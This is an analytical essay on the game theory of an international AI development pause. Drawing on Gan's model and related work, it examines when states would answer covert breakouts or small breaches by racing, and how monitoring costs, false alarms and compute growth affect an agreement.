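The kind of game the countries are in depends on whether an unanswered breakout beats mutual restraint (T against C) and whether racing in reply beats waiting (R against S).

| | Racing in reply pays (R > S) | Waiting pays (S > R) |
|---|---|---|
| **Breakout is tempting (T > C)** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Breakout is not tempting (C > T)** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

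Gan's baseline is a prisoner's dilemma, with T > C > R > S. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they end up in a race that both like less than mutual restraint. The same ordering also makes the threat of a race believable, because a country that sees its rival advance prefers to follow. An agreement with enough monitoring can use that threat to deter cheating.

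When S rises above R, the order becomes T > C > S > R and the game is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head toward each other, the one who swerves loses face, and a collision is the worst result for both. Each country wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so there are two stable outcomes, each with one country racing and the other holding back. A country that breaks out secretly is already committed when its rival finds out. The rival then holds back, because racing in reply would leave it worse off.

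Applying the paradox to a breakout therefore means claiming that the two countries are playing chicken. This requires both that racing looks catastrophic and that the violator wants to break out. At baseline values, the violator prefers breaking out to mutual restraint (T exceeds C) only while p1, the danger from a lone breakout, is below 34%. If p1 is 20%, the game becomes chicken once the danger from a race exceeds 53%. If p1 is 34%, the danger from a race would have to exceed 58%. The paradox applies only when the gap between the two risks is wide, so that breaking out alone looks fairly safe and racing looks disastrous.

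If the two risks are equal, there is no such region, because the temptation to break out disappears at 34% and the threat to race doesn't fail until 70%. A government that believed advanced AI would probably kill everyone, whoever built it, would have no reason to build it secretly, even without a rival's threat.

Several writers have argued that the AI race has this more hopeful form. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, assumes that only the winner's system matters, because the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, the game is then a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect if the other defects. The threshold depends on how the harm from catastrophe compares with the benefit of winning. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance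 of it is enough. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure. In both accounts a country would still race if its rival did, so the paradox does not arise. The case for expecting compliance depends on the violator seeing its own breach as dangerous, which is more plausible for a full breakout than for a slightly oversized training run.

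Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar in a more elaborate model of two AI firms. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop. A safety threshold rises at a steady pace, and whenever the leading firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends on how far the leader is above the threshold, so the lagging firm adds nothing to it.

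In this model, both firms racing forever is an equilibrium only up to a certain level of risk. Below that level, the profit from extra capability outweighs the extra chance of disaster, so each firm would carry out a threat to race forever. Above it, a leader whose rival always races would do better to slow down for a while, so the threat is no longer credible. The firms can still keep to a safe pace. Pulling ahead is less attractive because it exposes the firm to the disaster, and the lead is only temporary because the firm left behind can race until it catches up without adding to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care about profit, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

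In Gan's game, the injured side can reply only by racing to the end, not by catching up and then stopping. In the part of the game where the paradox holds, leaving out that second option may make the injured side look more helpless than it is. How much more helpless depends on whether catching up adds danger. Assuming it adds none seems optimistic if the country has to cut corners to catch up.

### Which side gives way

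Chicken has two stable outcomes, and the payoffs alone don't determine which country swerves. In Gan's baseline the countries have equal stakes, so either could be the violator. Suppose instead that the stronger country would get 60% of control in a contested race and the weaker 40%. If we put these shares into Proposition 3 and keep the danger from a lone violator at 20%, the weaker country is willing to race in reply until the danger of a race passes 46%, and the stronger until it passes 59%. Between those figures, only the stronger country can violate the agreement without expecting the other to race in reply.

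*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the opposite case. In a world it calls Subversion, the leading country pauses and the laggard races. Racing improves a country's chance of building superintelligence first, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of it, while a winner that paused has none. Because a country can pause and still win, one with a big enough lead may prefer to pause.

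Applying their formulas to one case shows how this happens. Suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice, and that the winner takes everything. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, the leader still wins about 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is under 6%. If the leader races too, that chance rises to 15%. The leader prefers to pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those two ratios, the laggard can race and expect the leader not to race in reply.

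The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the injured country has left if it waits. Gan assumes it loses all strategic control, so the country with more control at stake fights harder. Roussel and colleagues assume it still has a good chance of winning. Their "pause" looks more like slow, careful development than a freeze on capabilities, so Gan's assumption probably fits a restraint agreement better, at least once a breakout has gone far enough to be decisive. A leader that discovers a breakout early could be closer to the position Roussel and colleagues describe, with more time and less reason to take risks.

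### Why detection cannot replace a credible reply

One natural response to a possible breakout is to improve the inspections, and in the prisoner's dilemma that works. A country considering a breakout expects R if its rival finds out in time and T if it doesn't. It complies when that gamble is worth no more than C, which requires a chance of detection of at least

(T − C) ÷ (T − R).

At baseline this is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Inspectors don't have to be very good, because the gain from a successful breakout is modest compared with the loss from a failed one.

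Gan's Proposition 4 adds the price. Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the rate at which it would turn up a breakout per month, and let w be the response window, the time the injured side has to act before the breach becomes decisive. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). Each country pays η for every unit of m, and will not pay more in total than it gains from having an agreement, which is C − R. Both sides can keep an agreement if some level of monitoring satisfies

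ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η.

When the countries differ, the condition has to hold for each of them. In the baseline, η is 27 and the window at the start of the pause is 12 months. Deterrence then needs about 0.032 findings a month, a rate at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout. Neither country would accept more than 0.056 a month. Even at that rate, the chance of catching a breakout within the 12-month window is only about 49%. The agreement therefore relies on making a breakout not worth the risk, and would often fail to stop a country that tried one anyway.

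The analysis so far assumes that the injured country races when it learns of the breakout. If S exceeds R, it doesn't race, and the violator receives T whether or not anyone detects the breakout. With every parameter except p2 at its baseline value, breaking out yields 3.2 and complying yields 2.5. Inspectors who caught every breakout on the first day would not change either payoff.

The figures below use Gan's formulas and baseline inputs, with only the danger of a race changed.

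| Chance of catastrophe in a race (p2) | Racing in reply (R) | Waiting (S) | Does the injured side race? | Detection needed to deter a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.6 | Yes | 44% |
| 30% | 1.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 37% |
| 40% (baseline) | 1.0 | 0.6 | Yes | 32% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes | 28% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | No | No level is enough |
| 80% | −0.2 | 0.6 | No | No level is enough |

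As a race becomes more dangerous, the agreement at first becomes easier to keep. The punishment for a breakout hurts more, so a smaller chance of detection is enough to deter one, and the required chance falls to 27% just before the cutoff. Both countries would also pay more for monitoring, since they have more to lose if the agreement fails. But when the danger reaches about 53%, racing in reply becomes too painful for the country that would have to do it, and deterrence fails completely, as in the stability–instability paradox.

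Gan reaches the same result with a different set of risks. The baseline probabilities are Gan's own choices and are milder than those in the AI Futures Project scenario to which Gan fits the rest of the model. Under the scenario's own assumptions, a race that began at the start of the pause would have an 80% chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that the leader would then rather keep waiting than race in reply to a breakout, and that no monitoring could deter the breakout. In a less dangerous version, the chance is 28%, and the threat to race in reply is credible from the first day. People who work on AI risk hold views across that range and beyond it, so the game does not settle whether the paradox applies to real governments.

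### How far to trust the numbers

Gan writes that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, and calls the other national values illustrative. The cutoff is quite sensitive to them. The baseline makes sole control worth four times as much as survival without it, which implies that living under a rival's dominance carries a large fraction of the loss from dying. Some officials may feel that way, but many people would not. If survival were worth as much as control, with Y raised from 1 to 4, the threat to race would fail at a risk of 37%, and Gan's baseline risk of 40% would be enough to turn the game into chicken. If survival under a rival's control were worth nothing, the threat would hold up to a risk of 70%.

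The development costs, by contrast, lower the cutoff. In the baseline, advancing costs 0.6 more than pausing, which is more than half the value a country would still have under its rival. That seems far too much for a program that might use a few percent of national income. Without the difference in cost, the cutoff rises from 53% to 73%, so none of these percentages is a forecast. Proposition 3 depends less on these numbers, because it only compares what a country recovers by replying with what the reply costs and risks.

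In the game, the countries also choose only once, and a country that has started to advance cannot stop until the final outcome. This leaves out concern for reputation in later rounds and the possibility that the violator backs down when it sees its rival racing. If the violator might back down, the injured country could start to race even with S above R to force it to stop, much as Schelling's threats that leave something to chance are supposed to work. On the other hand, Gan assumes that a country racing in reply always recovers its full share of control as long as it learns of the breakout within the window. A country that found out late would probably recover less, so its threat would be weaker than the formula implies.

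The game's most important restriction for the paradox is that it allows only one kind of breach, a full breakout, which takes all of Z from the injured country if nobody responds. Snyder's argument was about lesser attacks. An unapproved training run or a small hidden cluster would take only part of Z, but racing in reply would be just as costly and dangerous as after a full breakout.

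## Why small breaches go unanswered and how they add up

A race harms the injured country equally whatever set it off, so some breaches must be too small to race over, even for a country that would certainly race in reply to a breakout. Gan does not work out where the line falls, but we can derive it from the payoffs if we assume that a partial breach does some fraction of the harm of an unanswered breakout, and that racing still leaves the injured country with R. The calculations for partial breaches below rest on these assumptions, which Gan does not make.

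### Breaches too small to race over

In Gan's baseline, mutual restraint (C) is worth 2.5 to each country. An unanswered breakout leaves the injured country with 0.6 (S), so it loses 1.9, of which 1.8 is strategic control and 0.1 is added danger. A race leaves it with 1.0 (R), a loss of 1.5. It will race only over a breach that costs it more than 1.5, which is 79% of the cost of a breakout. In general, the breach has to cost more than this fraction of a breakout:

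(C − R) ÷ (C − S).

The fraction rises with the danger of a race.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race (p2) | Cost of racing (C − R) | Largest breach that goes unanswered, as a share of a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 47% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 63% |
| 40% (baseline) | 1.5 | 79% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 95% |
| Above 53% | More than 1.9 | All of it |

At 40%, the threat to race is credible against a breakout but doesn't deter a breach half as damaging. This is very close to Snyder's original claim. It also means that small breaches can go unanswered even when the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a game of chicken.

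The exact percentages are not very reliable. If racing were no worse than pausing, the baseline share would fall from 79% to 47%. But a breach that does a tenth as much harm as a breakout would still be far below the threshold.

*The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests instead that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That is plausible for inspections or sanctions, which don't make AI more dangerous. But if enforcement means racing, the same worry makes enforcement less attractive. In the table, leaders who raise their estimate of the danger from 30% to 50% will tolerate breaches one and a half times as large.

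### A breakout in ten slices

Suppose the violator divides its breakout into ten breaches, each causing the injured country a loss of 0.19, and the injured country sees every one. After each breach, the injured country compares waiting with racing. In the last column of the table, each breach also improves the violator's position in any later race, so the injured country's expected share of control falls by two percentage points each time.

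| Breaches so far | Waiting | Racing, if the share of control stays at 50% | Racing, if the share falls by 2 points per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

If the share of control stays the same, the injured country races after the eighth breach, when waiting has become slightly worse than racing. In the case where the share falls, the country never races, because its position in a race worsens along with its position under the agreement. After the tenth breach it still has 0.60 under the agreement, against the 0.52 it would get by racing. Even a smaller drop of one percentage point per breach delays the reply until the tenth, and any drop above about 1.7 points prevents it.

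Shortsightedness explains only part of this. A government that sees where the series is heading does better, but it still lets seven breaches pass. After the eighth, it can tell that it won't answer the last two, which would leave it with 0.60. Racing at once is worth 0.62, so it races. A violator that expects this stops at seven. The injured country could have raced after the first breach, but that would have been worth only 0.95, and letting seven breaches pass leaves it with 1.17. In both versions of the example, a careful violator can take seven tenths of a breakout from a rival that fully understands what is happening.

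Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, says children invented salami tactics. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper, and before long the parents are telling the child not to swim out of sight. This works because no step differs enough from the last to make the parents object. Schelling applies the point to truces, whose small violations grow larger while "the day never comes when the camel's back breaks under a single straw".

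Tolerating a breach may also lead the violator to expect that the next one will be tolerated. Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union take California, then attacking in full force when it tries to take Texas. The Soviets, Schelling writes, "could sue for breach of promise", because the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas. If Washington let an illegal training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP pass, Beijing could reasonably conclude that the limit was now 2 × 10^24, and would have some grounds for surprise if the next run of that size started a race.

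Schelling also warns that salami tactics do not always work. The Soviet Union tried them in Cuba and found that the United States would tolerate only so much. The Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to draw an American response. Both cases show a weakness in the ten-slice example, which assumes the violator knows exactly how many breaches its rival will tolerate. A violator that estimates seven when the limit is four sets off the race it was trying to avoid, so a cautious violator would stop well short of its best estimate.

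### What small land grabs show

Most of the evidence on this tactic comes from territorial disputes. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) defines it as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence over a rival without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change that one state makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or try to undo it.

In Maass's model, the rival accepts the change when it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it could expect to save. Fear of further breaches can therefore justify a response that the first breach alone would not. With Gan's numbers, the injured country loses 0.19 from the first of ten breaches and would lose 1.71 from the other nine. Even if it had no later chance to reply, it would do better by racing only if it thought the other nine were at least 77% likely to follow, and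 finding one hidden cluster would seldom justify that much confidence.

Maass finds that salami tactics appeal most when retaliating would hurt the rival, the change is hard to reverse, the attempt demands little of the aggressor, the aggressor can calm fears about its next move, and the first gain makes others possible. The American annexation of Florida met all five conditions. In 1810 President Madison sent an agent to encourage rebels in Spanish West Florida, and he annexed the district around Baton Rouge a month after the rebels seized its fort. The United States took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured all but one of the remaining Spanish forts, and the following year Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida. Spain's empire in the Americas was already collapsing, and its leaders feared that a war with the United States would destroy what remained.

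Maass's other case is Russia, which detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in 2008 and annexed Crimea in 2014. American leaders quickly ruled out a military reply both times. The annexation of Crimea brought sanctions, which Russia's prime minister estimated had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept the peninsula. Maass connects the pattern to the stability–instability paradox. When the only reply is a destructive war over something of secondary importance, threats of extreme retaliation lose their credibility. The Florida case suggests that the problem is older than nuclear weapons and can arise whenever replying would do the victim more harm than it can bear.

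Maass chose both cases because they fit the model, so they show how the tactic works but not how often states use it. Dan Altman's counts are a better guide to its frequency. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory*, he counted 112 times that states seized territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 times that they obtained it through public threats. Altman's earlier thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 were aimed at gray areas, meaning ambiguous borders or islands lying awkwardly between two countries. Gray areas made it easier to gain something without starting a war.

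Governments presumably seize what they expect to keep, so these counts overrepresent places where the victim was unlikely to fight. They also include misjudgments. NSI's slides on Altman's research (2018) describe a miscalculated Russian or Chinese fait accompli as probably the most likely route to war with either country. The lesson from the slides that applies most directly to AI is that a credible threat against an all-out attack does not imply a credible threat against a fait accompli.

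An AI breach would satisfy some of Maass's conditions better than a land grab does. It would be harder to reverse, because researchers would keep what they had learned even if inspectors shut down the cluster. It may also require few resources. But Florida was a secondary concern for Spain, as Crimea was for the United States, when those governments gave way. Strategic control over advanced AI would be one of each government's main concerns, which should make both quicker to see a small breach as the start of something larger.

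A land grab is public and forces the victim to choose a response at once, but a hidden training run forces no choice until somebody discovers it. By then several breaches may have accumulated, and the victim could face the situation in the fourth row of the table without having faced those in the first three.

### What makes an AI breach small

Territory is measured in square kilometers, but the size of an AI breach has at least three measures, and a breach can be large by one and small by another. Inspectors would mostly count compute. The injured country would care more about how much capability the violator gained and how long the advantage lasted.

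In its supplement on covert projects, the Plan A team estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the United States' execution of the plan's policies are competent. The range is an 80% confidence interval from the team's own modeling, and its members say they had differing intuitions and remain quite uncertain.

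A small share can still be a lot of hardware. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, so the range runs from about 200,000 to 2.8 million. The upper end is about two and a half times the size of the largest AI data center that Epoch AI listed in spring 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which had the equivalent of 1.1 million.

An independent figure is less reassuring. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them, and analysts could probably trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million, or about 5%. This is a rough ceiling on how many chips could be hidden worldwide when no agreement requires countries to declare them, so it doesn't contradict the lower Plan A estimate. But it suggests that much depends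 on getting a good count before the deal begins.

Inspectors can't judge the size of a breach from the one site they find, because that site could be the whole breach or a twentieth of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers can combine widely separated clusters for a single training run, and concludes that even small amounts of compute are likely to be a concern.

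Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. In one branch of Plan A, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while AI research done in the open uses roughly 100 million. The covert project has only 0.5% as much compute, but under Gan's assumption it would run at about 7% of the speed of a single program that used all 100 million. The breach is therefore some fourteen times larger when measured by research speed than by chip count, though a project at 7% of full speed is still slow.

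The amount of compute used in a breach can also understate its effect. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a secret discovery that put the violator one year ahead would triple the value of every chip it had, including the legal ones. The experiments behind such a discovery might use very little compute.

How long a violator's advantage lasts depends partly on the kind of agreement. Under Plan A, the two governments raise the ceiling on capabilities together, so a model slightly above this year's ceiling may be legal by next year, which would end the advantage. Under a halt meant to last decades, the same model would stay ahead until someone caught the violator or the agreement ended. An advantage can also fade because rivals learn from each other. In Gan's calibration, diffusion alone closes about a tenth of the gap between leader and follower each month, which would halve a lead in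 six or seven months. But that rate is for a follower that is actively developing AI, and a country that keeps to a pause gains no ground on the violator.

A breach that is small on one measure is therefore easy to present as small on all of them. The violator can point to the small chip count, and the injured government may find it hard to prove that the gain in capability was more serious.

### Ambiguous evidence and false alarms

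The important word in the Plan A estimate is "unambiguous". American intelligence agencies might well notice signs of a diversion on that scale and still be unable to prove it. Gan's game has no room for this situation, because every finding in it is true. Adding doubt is easy, however. Let *g* be the injured country's confidence that a reported breakout is real. Racing is worth 1.0 in either case, because a race with an innocent rival is still a race. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the report is right and 2.5 if it is wrong. Racing is better only when

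*g* > (C − R) ÷ (C − S),

which is 79% again. The country has to be at least 79% sure of a full breakout before it races. Doubt and smallness also multiply. If it is 90% sure that there has been a breach, the breach must be at least 88% of a breakout to justify racing, and no degree of certainty would justify racing over a breach half that size.

When breakouts are rare, it is hard for a government to become 79 percent sure that its rival is breaking out. If it puts the chance at one in ten before any report arrives, the evidence would have to be about 34 times as likely to appear if the rival were breaking out as if it were complying. An agreement that deters well makes this harder, because the more confident each government is that the other is complying, the more readily it will dismiss a suspicious report as an error.

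Doubt also gives the violator an excuse. Schelling describes how a state tests a commitment by trespassing and, if it meets resistance, pretends the trespass was accidental or unauthorized. If it meets none, it continues, and the trespass becomes a precedent. The injured side often has its own reasons to accept the excuse, just as people with a good legal claim will forgive an honest mistake because going to court is expensive. President Monroe rebuked Jackson firmly enough to persuade Spain's negotiator that the general had acted alone, and Secretary of State John Quincy Adams then used Jackson's conquests as leverage in the negotiations over Florida. Putin said the soldiers in unmarked uniforms who took over Crimea were local self-defense groups, and admitted only later that Russian troops had been behind them.

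Such excuses are sometimes true. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that many attempts to seize small pieces of land since 1945 stem from the career incentives of military officers. AI laboratories would have many similar incentives. A company or an ambitious research director could exceed a limit for commercial reasons without any order from the government, and a government that wanted the results could choose not to ask where they came from. A rival government looking at the cluster of chips would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

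Vague rules provide more excuses. An AI agreement would have gray areas like Altman's, such as whether two related training runs count as one, or whether a model that matches the ceiling on some tasks and beats it on others has exceeded it. A limit stated in FLOP leaves less to argue about than one stated in capabilities, but it is less closely tied to what the two governments care about.

False alarms make it unattractive to punish breaches automatically, for instance by having the agreement dissolve itself whenever inspectors report a violation. This would remove a government's choice not to race over a small breach, but a mistaken report would also end the agreement. Suppose the inspectors have a 1% chance of raising a false alarm each month. Over a 36-month pause, the chance of at least one is 30%, and each country loses 0.46 on average, nearly a third of what it gained from having an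 agreement. At 2% a month, the agreement would more likely than not end in a race that neither side had provoked.

Frequent false alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because a country that may end up in a race anyway loses less by cheating. At baseline, deterring a breakout requires a 32% chance that the violator's rival finds out in time. With a 30% chance of a false alarm over the life of the pause, the required chance of detection rises to about 53%.

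Inspectors could reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before reporting a breach, but the higher the standard of proof, the larger the breaches that go unreported. The governments could also allow time for an investigation, which is sensible if the response window is long enough. Neither measure removes the trade-off between false alarms and missed breaches. A trigger sensitive enough to catch a breach a tenth as damaging as a breakout would probably go off by mistake too often for either government to accept it.

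### Do small breaches gain anything?

So far, each breach has counted as an equal share of a breakout, but AI may not work that way. Perhaps a country gains little strategic advantage until its systems reach a certain capability, such as being able to take over AI research, and then gains it all at once. An illegal training run that fell short of that point would break the agreement without hurting anyone, so other countries would have little reason to punish it.

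If this is right, salami tactics fail, because a country can't divide its breakout into portions that are all too small to answer. In the example, the injured country would lose nothing from the first nine breaches and the full 1.9 from the tenth. It would lose only 1.5 by racing, so it would respond to the tenth breach by racing.

Two calculations support this view. Plan A estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade. Gan simulates a follower that begins a full breakout on the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits until the end. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen position, but then it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and, less than four months later, is first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If arriving first is all that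 matters, even that breakout would not have been decisive. Gan therefore has to assume in the game that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it before either side reached the final milestone.

That assumption seems reasonable, since a moderately better system might already help with cyberattacks or weapons design.

 

Gan's square-root assumption would make the early breaches the most valuable. If the harm to the injured country followed the same curve, the first tenth of a breakout's compute would do it 0.60 of harm, about three times as much as when the harm is divided evenly. The country would then race after the seventh breach instead of the eighth, which still leaves six unanswered. The tactic of small breaches fails only if nearly all the harm comes in one step.

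Even then, earlier breaches could matter by helping the violator prepare for the last one. Chips, trained staff and tested methods may have no strategic value until the violator crosses the threshold, and still determine how well each side would do in a race. If ten breaches had cut the injured country's share of control by 20 percentage points, racing after the tenth would be worth 0.52 and waiting 0.60, so the country would let the decisive breach pass as well.

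Even governments too frightened to attempt a breakout might risk small breaches, because their fear would also lead them to set a lower limit, and going slightly over a low limit isn't very dangerous.

MIRI's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is a limit of this kind. Against the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI argues that its agreement would make large covert projects hard to hide. A low limit also means that a small project could exceed it without doing much harm. But ten doublings, each perhaps too minor for another government to start racing in response, would take a training run from 10^24 to about 10^27 FLOP. To stop the series in time, the injured government would have to know roughly where in that range the danger begins, and nobody can say with much confidence.

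## How the threat to race changes as a pause lengthens

The calculations so far have held the danger of a race fixed, but a pause in AI development could last for years, and the danger would probably change during that time. If both countries kept working on AI safety, a race that began in the third year might be much less likely to end in catastrophe than one that began on the first day. If they also kept building chips, a later race would be faster, and a country that discovered a breakout would have less time to respond.

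### Safety research makes racing more survivable

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance of catastrophe in a given month. Part of the hazard comes from using a system of a given capability, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge lowers both parts at every later level of capability. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the later hazard to 36% of what it would have been.

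A pause can speed up safety research by freeing compute. Gan assumes that a laboratory at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety. If it moved all its capability compute to safety, safety research would have eleven times as much. The laboratory would learn only about 2.2 times as fast under Gan's formula, because returns diminish, but a year at that rate would still cut the later hazard to about 11%.

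In Gan's simulation, two countries that race from the start have an 80% chance of catastrophe. If they first pause together and do safety research, the chance falls to 27% with a 12-month pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36 months. As the risk of racing in reply falls, the threat to do so can become credible even if it was not at first.

These figures assume that the first country to reach the final milestone ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop it. Gan calls this assumption substantive. If the other country's program stays dangerous until it also finishes, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79%. A race after two years of safety research would then be about as dangerous as a race on the first day in Gan's main version, and the threat to race would probably still not be credible.

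### Growing compute shortens the response window

While both countries respect a pause, the capability gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes that compute still doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that breaks out later starts from the same position with more chips, so it reaches the leader's frozen position sooner. Gan treats this catch-up time as the time the leader has to respond, which shrinks as the pause lengthens, and describes the effect as a clock on the agreement.

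The figures below come from Gan's baseline, in which a race is worth 1.0 to each country and carries a 40% risk throughout.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter a breakout | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
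| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9 of the proposed 36-month pause, the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months and the required rate reaches 0.056 findings a month, the most either country would pay for. Gan calls an agreement "supportable" up to that date. Afterwards, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but each country would do better to race than to pay for them.

The date is sensitive to Gan's inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The date falls to month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its program after a finding, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. Slower compute growth would push the date back, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect it, since investors are unlikely to spend enormous sums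 while the returns remain so uncertain.

A fixed inspection standard can also become too loose as a pause lengthens. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breakout are fast enough if it begins at the start of the pause. But if it begins at month 12, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen position more than a month before they find it.

Safety research can also extend how long the agreement can be supported. Suppose the agreement requires the follower to match the leader's safety work, and inspectors verify that it does. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. Applied to the baseline, that cut makes the agreement more valuable and a breakout less tempting, which moves the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. There is still a gain unless verifying the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

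### An agreement with an opening date

The baseline omits the effect of safety research on the danger of a race. Gan includes it in the run that uses the scenario's own risks, where the 80% chance of catastrophe keeps the leader from racing in response to cheating on the first day. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the threat to race credible, and the agreement can be sustained from then until month 10.4.

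| Danger of a race at the start | When the threat to race is credible | When the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the scenario's own risk) | From month 6.1 | Months 6.1 to 10.4 |
| 40% (baseline, held fixed) | From the start | Months 0 to 18.9 |
| 28% (lower-risk case) | From the start | Months 0 to 0.1 |

The agreement works for only about four months in the high-risk case and about three days in the low-risk case. A country gains less by avoiding a race when the race is safer, so in the low-risk case the gain doesn't justify the cost of inspections. Halving that cost extends the low-risk agreement only to month 5.3. The same effect presumably helps end the high-risk agreement at month 10.4, because the safety research that makes the threat credible also makes a race less damaging to the violator.

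An agreement could be weakest in its first months, when both governments are most afraid of a race. Fear alone might keep them compliant during that period, since breaking out would also be dangerous for the violator. But each would be relying on the other's fear or good faith, and the threat of a race would add no further deterrence.

Gan examines each date separately and does not model governments that renew or renegotiate the agreement. A government that expected the threat to become credible in six months might tolerate a lot until then. The dates are therefore better evidence that the window for an agreement can open and close than of when it would do so.

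### Rivals closer in compute

The weak follower in Gan's main example is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so catching up takes twelve months instead of six. A follower with more compute of its own slows down less. If diffusion supplies only 41% of its initial progress, it catches up in 7.6 months, and the last supportable date falls from month 18.9 to month 2.5. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is supportable at the baseline cost of monitoring.

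When the countries also have equal capability, a secret program puts the violator ahead at once. The response window then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. An agreement is never supportable if six months of full-speed progress is enough, but it is supportable until month 12.4 if the violator needs twelve months of such progress.

This matters for Plan A, which would deliberately narrow the gap between the United States and China. According to Forethought, China would go from about a tenth of American compute before the deal to more than half in 2040, and it would catch up on algorithms because companies would have to publish them. Applying Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader to these ratios, we find that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must be at least 2.9 months behind for an agreement to be supportable at the start, while one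 with China's 2040 share must be at least 8.0 months behind. Publishing algorithms would therefore tend to shrink the gap while the gap required for an agreement grew. But China might not sign a deal that kept it behind, so getting any agreement may require accepting some loss of response time.

### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Tom Davidson's July 2026 criticism of Plan A is about the same build-up of compute over a longer period. Plan A holds back improvements in algorithms while letting the world's stock of chips grow. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with tinder.

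Davidson estimates that compute under Plan A grows about a hundredfold by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very rapidly. Davidson attributes to the Plan A team an estimate that ten times as much compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal, and if it failed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a single day in 2040.

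Unused algorithms would also accumulate during a pause, because companies would keep publishing new ones even when the deal prohibited their use. A violator could then adopt all the banned ones at once. The number of companies and countries with enough compute for a very fast intelligence explosion would also rise through the 2030s. Davidson worries that a government might then break the deal because it feared someone else was about to.

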